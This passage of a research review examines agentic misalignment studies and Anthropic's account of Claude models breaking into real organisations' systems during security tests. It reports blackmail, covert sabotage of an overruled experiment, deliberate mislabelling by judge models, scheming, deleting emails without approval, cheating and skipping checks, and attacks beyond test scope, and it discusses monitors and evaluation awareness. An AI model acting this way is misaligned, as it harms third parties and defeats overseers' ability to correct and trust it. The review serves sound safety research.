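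Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. It relies on striking anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a gig worker and lied to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested the gig-work site and did the browsing for the model. Control conditions are also often missing or too weak to support the conclusion. In one study, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions either wrongly or correctly, and the models did so. The researchers then warned governments that models might hide their abilities, although the result also fits the simpler explanation that models follow instructions.

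They add that a menacing cover story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If a prompt told a model to recommend one dessert but also mentioned that another was better, nobody would worry if the model wavered between them. A prompt that tells a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down has the same structure, but researchers may describe the wavering as resistance to shutdown.

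One of their main examples is the blackmail scenario, whose designers, they note, acknowledged ruling out other ways to reach the goal and putting strong pressure on the model. They think the results show that models can produce blackmail but reveal little about how often models would do so in a less contrived setting. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing improvisation of a gangster on stage doesn't reveal how the actor behaves at home.

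Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that a single case is enough when the worst outcome would be a catastrophe. They respond that a case nobody has replicated can't show whether the behavior was a lasting tendency or an accident, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They also expect the objection that scheming can be a form of following instructions, and respond that conduct which merely follows instructions shouldn't be called scheming. Such conduct could still do harm, but they find it much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals nobody gave it.

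The explanation that the model is only playing a role is less convincing for agents. An agent that sends a blackmail email because it is playing a role has still sent the email. Everything it reads also influences how it acts, including emails from people who have no authority over it. If a model will adopt whatever role its emails suggest, that is itself a disposition, and a company would want to know about it before giving the model an email account.

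The criticism about frequency is harder to answer. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". A demonstration made for that purpose can reasonably use the scenario most likely to produce a vivid result, but that means it can't be used to estimate how often agents would blackmail anyone at work.

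### Removing the threat or the opportunity

Summerfield and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, running control conditions. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 35 scenarios in seven industries, including finance, health care and law. Its design is based on the fraud triangle, a theory in criminology that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

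In each scenario, an agent does two or three simple office tasks. Along the way it comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or to cut its access to data, and an opportunity, such as a chance to deceive its operators or sabotage their work. The researchers left out the urgent deadlines of earlier tests and never stated the threat or opportunity outright. They ran ten models 25 times on each scenario, then repeated the scenarios without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of runs with misconduct.

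| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
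| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs when both the threat and the opportunity were present, and in 0.3% when both were removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of runs with both present. Changing either the situation or the model eliminated nearly all the misconduct, so the misconduct was an interaction effect between the two.

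These results count against the view that the scenario alone or the model alone determines misbehavior. Sonnet 4.6 did not misbehave in the scenarios where Gemini did, and Gemini misbehaved noticeably less when the threat and the opportunity were removed.

The most effective change to the situation also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 mini and nano misbehaved slightly more often without a threat than with one, so a company using them would gain nothing by hiding threats from its agents and would have to remove opportunities for misconduct instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in more than a third of runs when either the threat or the opportunity was removed.

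To examine whether the models understood what they were doing, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model check each agent's written reasoning for awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that using it would be wrong, and a stated justification. Gemini 3 Flash showed all four in only 30% of its responses, well below its rate of misconduct. Sonnet 4.6 showed all four in 99.8% and almost never misbehaved. Some of Gemini's misconduct may therefore come from failing to understand the situation, although a model's written reasoning may leave out much of what produced its answer.

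### Giving the agent a goal of its own

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) kept the models fixed and changed the goals in their prompts. It tested older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 400 scenarios, each with a short task that the agent can complete honestly.

In baseline runs, an automated monitor classed 21.7% to 31.9% of runs as scheming, depending on the model. Adding pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate by only 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised it to 74.4% for o1, 75.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 80% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

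This is weaker evidence than it looks that the prompt matters more than the model. In one example, the prompt tells an agent auditing a bank that its long-term goal is to secure lasting access and make sure the company keeps using it. An agent that then tries to secure lasting access is following its prompt, which is the ambiguity that Summerfield and colleagues complain about. The rates with nothing added are better evidence of the models' own tendencies.

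Even those rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial run. Their monitor also seems to flag runs as scheming too readily. On a sample that people had checked, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that did involve scheming) were both 83.03%. This is possible only if the monitor also flagged every innocent run in the sample. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than any single rate.

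Ruan and colleagues also tested the effect of oversight, which is part of the system. In a version with a long-term goal and a mild hint to pursue it, they told some agents that people were monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. The scheming rate rose by about five percentage points in all three closed models, for example from 70.9% to 76.5% in o1. A difference of this size is close to what chance could produce in any one model, but none of the three showed the decrease a company would hope for.

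### Changing one sentence

The cleanest of these experiments involves no threat to the agent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. They used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused a task on ethical grounds, such as helping to maintain a surveillance system. The correct label was always "non-compliant", regardless of how admirable the refusal was.

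One sentence in the prompt described what the company would do with the labels. In the standard version, the company would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models, and in the reversed version it would use "compliant" ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with the standard sentence and 3.3% with the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6% and 16.7%, and the rate was 27.8% when the prompt didn't mention consequences.

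The transcripts, the question and the judging model stayed the same, so the sentence must have caused the change in labels. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that an honest label would train future models to obey harmful requests. This is evidence of a disposition to protect certain values, which the sentence brings out.

Models from other companies gave fewer wrong labels with the standard sentence, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these figures, because they picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and didn't search as hard for subjects that might influence the other models.

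They then gave the judges an option to decline, which addresses the complaint that the blackmail scenario closed off every alternative. Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrong labels fell from 82.2% to 26.7%, Opus 4.8's from 74.4% to 16.7%, and Mythos Preview's from 85.6% to 4.4%. Much of the misconduct therefore depended on the lack of an acceptable alternative, but some continued even when the models could decline.

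Defining the labels more strictly had a different effect on each model. Under a rule that any refusal, even an ethical one, counts as non-compliant, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. Mythos Preview also gave few wrong labels, but in 75.6% of calls it returned no valid label, mostly because it refused the task.

The experiment also matters for groups of agents, because companies use models to check other models. Lynch and colleagues had an auditing agent run a test of another agent and then label it. With the standard sentence, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. With the sentence reversed, none of the 30 labels was wrong. An agent that sabotages work it objects to might therefore escape notice if the model checking it shares the objection, and testing the first agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

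### One scenario, twelve models

Lynch and colleagues tested directly for sabotage by running different models through the same scenario. In the scenario, an agent at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment that would alter another model, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although most sometimes blocked or changed the experiment openly.

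The researchers developed this scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's high rate is therefore weaker evidence, since they may have found the version that affected it most. But they worked just as deliberately on Opus 4.5, which interfered openly in eight runs and never covertly. This supports the view that how well the scenario suits each model doesn't fully explain the difference between them.

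Twenty runs are too few for finer comparisons. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as 16%, based on the statistical method Lynch and colleagues used for their error bars.

Results also varied between runs of the same model in the same scenario. In a test where a company founder tries to hide a payment from investors, GPT-5.5 altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one other run it refused to send a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. A model's disposition can make such actions more likely without determining which one a particular user will get.

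### Newer models and the published scenarios

The original blackmail scenario no longer produces much blackmail. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) reran it, along with a corporate espionage scenario, on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to test whether prompting a model to consider everyone affected by its decision would reduce misconduct. None of the 48 runs involved a harmful action, with or without the prompt, so there was no misconduct to reduce. Cooper and Velásquez think the most likely reason is that developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long.

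The test included only six runs of the blackmail scenario for each model. A model that blackmails 7% of the time would have about a 65% chance of not doing so in any of six runs. All 12 runs of the blackmail scenario with the special prompt also reached their length limit before the model stated its final choice, although its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail.

A model's measured rate of misalignment can fall because the model improved broadly or because it was trained on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training and a blackmail rate of 0%. Kutasov and colleagues consider training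 on near-copies of a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

The *AM-Bench* results fit this account. In its unfamiliar scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 0.2%. GPT-5.4 nano, which did nothing harmful in Cooper and Velásquez's 12 runs, misbehaved in 18.5%. The two results for GPT-5.4 nano aren't directly comparable, because *AM-Bench* counts many kinds of misconduct besides blackmail and espionage. Still, they show why good behavior on a famous test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

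### When the model suspects a test

Improvement is also hard to measure because models can detect that they are probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave well for that reason. Researchers can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it there.

One way round this is to intervene inside the network. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. So part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But 7% is far below the 96% that Opus 4 reached in 2025, which suggests that most of the improvement is real. That comparison involves two different models, though, and the intervention may have left some awareness of the test or disturbed something else.

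Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs, compared with four of the eight in which it didn't mention a test. These are too few runs to show an effect, but a model might play the villain because it takes the situation for fiction, and its sabotage rate in the test would then overstate the danger.

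Better scenarios can reduce the problem of evaluation awareness but not remove it. A researcher can add or remove a threat, an opportunity or a way out and see what changes, but can't compare a test with a real deployment in the same way, because every scenario a researcher sets up is a test.

### From a scenario to a deployment

Scenarios can show that two models behave differently in the same circumstances, or that one model behaves differently when the circumstances change. Both comparisons are good evidence about what contributes to misconduct in the test. The amount of misconduct to expect in deployment also depends on how often those circumstances arise.

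A rough calculation with the *AM-Bench* figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, that one job in 20 involves both a threat and an opportunity, and that the rest involve neither. The expected rate of misconduct is

0.05 × 62.1% + 0.95 × 0.3% ≈ 3.4%

Nearly all of it comes from the jobs with a threat and an opportunity, so removing those would be an effective remedy. If such jobs are one in 1,000 instead, the expected rate is

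0.001 × 62.1% + 0.999 × 0.3% ≈ 0.36%

Now more than four fifths of the misconduct comes from ordinary jobs. The model is the same in both cases, but the company would need to look for the problem in different places. The second result also depends heavily on the 0.3% figure, which is only about three runs out of 875. Zhang and colleagues found that their automated judge sometimes mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, so even those three runs may not have involved misconduct.

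Lynch and colleagues based one scenario on a real event in which an agent published an attack on a software maintainer. Scenarios like this use circumstances that have occurred, but they don't show how common those circumstances are. A company could estimate that from its own logs by counting how often its agents read about plans to replace or restrict them while having the means to interfere.

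## How long tasks and stored memory change an agent's conduct

Most of the tests described so far start an agent with an empty history and end after one short job. In real use, an agent may work for hours and keep notes for months. If it misbehaves late in that period, the model may have had the tendency all along but needed time to show it. Or the accumulated text may have led to conduct that the same weights wouldn't otherwise produce. The weights don't change during an ordinary task, so any change in conduct must come from the model's input or from chance.

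### The agent's own earlier output

An agent's prompt includes its earlier outputs, so an agent that has done something 50 times is reading 50 examples of doing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this causes goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. In the harder versions, they told the agent to minimise the portfolio's emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a set size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size and then sell its polluting shares.

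GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Agents were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Much of the drift therefore consisted of leaving earlier decisions in place.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell, so text length wasn't the main problem. They then restored the rounds but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past output, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't trade at all, which is different from adopting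 the wrong goal.

Newer models seem to have overcome the simple form of goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran seven newer model versions in the same simulation for 30 rounds, with emails and news pressing them to abandon profit for the environment. The models showed almost no drift. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal after the same handover. In a simulated emergency room, nearly all the models recovered from this kind of handover.

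The drift therefore depended on both the history and the model. A test with an empty history would have given all seven models near-perfect scores and hidden a difference that matters to any company whose agents take over one another's work.

### Rules that summaries leave out

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100.

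The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the rule wasn't the only cause. In at least one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

Stronger models also omit rules when they summarize their work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the agents were told to keep constraints in their summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

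Compacting more often had little effect on the task scores of the two models with the longest context windows. An agent can reread its files afterward to see what it has built, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is gone. Someone who tracks only whether the work gets done may therefore not notice that the rule is missing.

It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use. In a sample of real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions. Summaries rarely dropped descriptions of what to build, but they dropped more than a third of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of instructions on average, but they inserted the instructions into very long histories, many of them assembled from unrelated conversations, and mostly used open models to write the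 summaries.

A rule's absence from a summary also doesn't prove that the summary caused the misconduct. Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their programming tasks began before the first compaction. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to include that rule in a summary, in which case the cheating would cause the omission.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, paired a model that writes the summary with a model that acts on it. Each test included a company rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each pairing.

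| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The table shows that violations depend on both the summariser and the acting model, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. The summariser matters a great deal, since GLM's summaries made every agent safer. But with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%.

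Chen also compared company rules with norms that models tend to follow unprompted, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Across seven models, compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points and violations of these norms by only 6. This is a good argument for training important limits into the model, because a summary can't delete them. But a developer can't train in every customer's spending limit. The scaffold can preserve those rules instead, and adding the rule back after every summary brought violations down to zero. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and violations were much rarer with longer ones.

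### Notes carried into later sessions

Memory can preserve a mistake long after the conversation that produced it. Stored text can also be corrupted, by accident or on purpose. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that it may become "silently authoritative", so that the agent treats a passing remark as established fact. Even an accurate record of a harmless conversation can cause problems.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent was then given a high-stakes task, such as making a large payment to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66%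 to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Part of the problem arose when the agent wrote the note. It turned a user's remark about one chore into a standing rule never to ask, and a model that graded the notes judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. The rest arose when the agent read its memory. Agents that received the original transcript instead of notes still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of cases, so deleting badly worded notes would solve only part of the problem.

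The models differed, but none was resistant to everything. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions rightly correcting outdated software tests, then faced programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. Their notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and barely affected Claude Fable 5's. But after users complained that feedback was too gentle, Fable 5's notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

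In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether any extra text would have this effect. They stored users' traits, such as impatience or thrift, in the agents' memory and gave the agents tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Agents chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. All eight models showed the effect, though the researchers had refined the scenarios to bring it out.

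An agent's work may change as its memory grows, which makes it harder to show that the memory is making its conduct worse. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the energy company Enron. Its violations, such as revealing private information, accumulated over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers then saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and asked the agent the same questions with each copy. Violations caused by the memory became more common as it grew, even though nobody had planted anything harmful in it.

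### Agents that rewrite their own tools and methods

Some agents also write programs for their own later use or reorganise the steps they follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that improve themselves by changing their memory, tools, workflow or model, and only changes to the model alter its weights.

A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code when it had no memory. After three rounds of ordinary programming work, with its own summary of successful strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%. Telling it to treat these memories only as references raised the figure to 66.9%.

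Agents also made tools for one job and reused them on a more sensitive one. On average across eight models, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

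In a third experiment, a program searched for the workflow that performed best on coding tasks and chose one that generated three answers and combined them. With this seemingly harmless workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. The model had not changed, so a certificate for it would still have been formally valid.

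Undoing such a change may take more than restoring the original instructions. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested agents with an editable description of themselves. One model's answers remained different after the researchers restored the original description but kept the memories formed under the edited one. Those memories may have preserved the change, but the model may also have been reacting to the change of prompt.

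### Random failures and consistent ones

A long task may also make an agent less predictable without pushing it towards any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two agents each have to pay a £100 invoice. One always pays £110, so its squared error is 100 and its incoherence is 0. The other pays £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its incoherence is 1 because its average is right.

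Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, so harder problems don't fully explain it. But the length may be a symptom, since a model that has already gone wrong may take more steps. Allowing models more reasoning usually reduced the share of error from variance slightly.

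Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That reading of the data is reasonable, but the tasks mostly had clear right answers and little conflict between what training rewarded and what people wanted. The paper acknowledges that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing. Claude Opus 4 failed very consistently in the blackmail scenario.

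Random failures can still come from the model, because a tendency to err unpredictably can also be in the weights. But when failures are random, evaluators learn little from a single run, and repeated runs or outside checks may catch more than a search for hidden goals.

Memory can also turn a random failure into a consistent one. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until it happened to grant an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed, though they measured safety with only ten test questions at a time.

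### Two copies of one model after a month

Identical agents installed at two companies could behave very differently a month later. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which researchers moved memories from an agent with an authoritarian persona into agents with a different persona. The memories alone changed the recipients' measured behaviour, although persona and the choice of model also mattered.

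Suppose 1,000 companies use agents running on Sonnet 4.6, and users at 100 of them have told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. If those 100 agents skip a necessary check 80% of the time and the others almost never do, the average is about 8%. None of the agents skips checks at that rate, and a test of the model without stored memory would describe only the 900 whose users hadn't objected. The earlier calculation of harm over many actions has the same weakness because it assumes a fixed rate, which memory can change.

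The weights still explain a good deal. Liang and colleagues' notes shifted several models' behavior in the same direction, which suggests a shared disposition to apply a user's preference too widely. A developer can test a new model for this by comparing its behavior with a standard set of memories and with none. If agents with different histories fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be in the model. If only some fail, the developer needs to compare their stored memories.

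A company's own safety test therefore has to include the agent's current memory and be repeated as that memory grows. Zhu and Cai's formula puts memory in the scaffold, H, which correctly describes the agent as it runs today. But the model often wrote that memory in response to particular users and events, so the memory also reflects M, U and E. A company that upgrades to a new model but keeps the old notes has replaced the weights without fully resetting the agent.

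## The Claude security-test incidents: faulty set-up or misaligned model

In 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It first attributed this mainly to the test set-up. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the records of the runs, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

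### Four break-ins

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, built the environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look. In each run, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

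Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the data from its fictional target, found a real company with a nearly identical name, and attacked that instead. It did this in four separate runs.
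- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it went on to break into an outsider's system.

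Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and found the first three cases, but missed the Opus 4.6 case from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

### How the explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that the models were mistaken about where they were. A model that is told to attack things in an exercise, and that nothing outside the exercise is reachable, has some excuse for attacking whatever it finds. Even so, Anthropic wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 had gone to fell short of ideal behaviour. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models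 was the one that stopped.

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The full assessment, which followed on 9 September, identified the alignment issues as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

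Anthropic also withdrew its conclusion that the models believed they were in a simulation. It had relied on the models repeatedly writing that they were, and it now thought this was too little evidence for such a strong claim. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Someone who read only this reasoning could take the conclusion for either an honest mistake or a convenient one.

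### Replaying a run with the evidence changed

In reaching the new verdict, Anthropic drew on a closer reading of the models' reasoning, questions inserted into the transcripts, examination of the networks' internal activity, and resampling experiments.

In resampling, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just read, and let the model continue from there many times. Another model grades whether each continuation includes the harmful action. The researchers compare these grades with those for continuations of the unedited transcript. The weights and the rest of the history are the same, so a reliable difference must come from the edit. Lynch and colleagues used the same logic when they changed one sentence in a prompt, but resampling starts from something an agent really did.

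Resampling has weaknesses. The edited text may not look like anything a real system would produce, and the model restarts with its earlier misconduct still in its input, which may make it more likely to continue misbehaving. Anthropic trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

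### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could distinguish a real system from a simulated one. They showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the results as coming from a real system in about 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%.

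The gap probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the model's answers changed during the run while the prompt stayed the same. When researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, the share of answers that said yes peaked at about 88%, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. That share fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

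The scaffold may also have influenced these answers. Admissions of possible harm fell to almost zero after the scaffold first replaced the history with a summary, then rose to about 40% after it did so a second time.

The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question called the answer a private note, in 27% of answers compared with 13% of ordinary ones. Tools that examine the network's internal activity gave weaker evidence of unspoken doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

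### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

The resampling results are harder to reconcile with the July account. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate information. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the targets weren't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

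The model's belief about whether the host was real still affected its behavior when the evidence was explicit. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. It seems to have needed near certainty that the host was real before it would stop, whereas a careful human tester would have stopped once there was a serious possibility of harming strangers.

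The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. It resembles the finding by Arike and colleagues that agents tend to copy their own past output. It doesn't show that a rule at the top of the prompt would fade just as quickly, because the researchers inserted these reminders after the misconduct was under way. A rule given at the start might have kept the model from choosing the plan. But the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and an opening instruction may not have kept its influence for that long.

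### Other models stopped for other reasons

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable from the test network. In unchanged replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

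The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be fragile. When researchers replayed the run from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A low rate like this can still add up. If each block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping at some point in 400 actions would be

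1 − 0.945⁴⁰ ≈ 90%

But if a model that has decided to continue tends to keep making the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

A change to the set-up had a much larger effect. Researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In every replay, the research model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in all, using a command that didn't work. A working way to end the task might have prevented both break-ins without any change to the weights, which is good evidence for analysing the system.

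### Comparing models in a re-enactment

To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. A separate test used ordinary coding jobs that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table gives the percentage of runs with misconduct.

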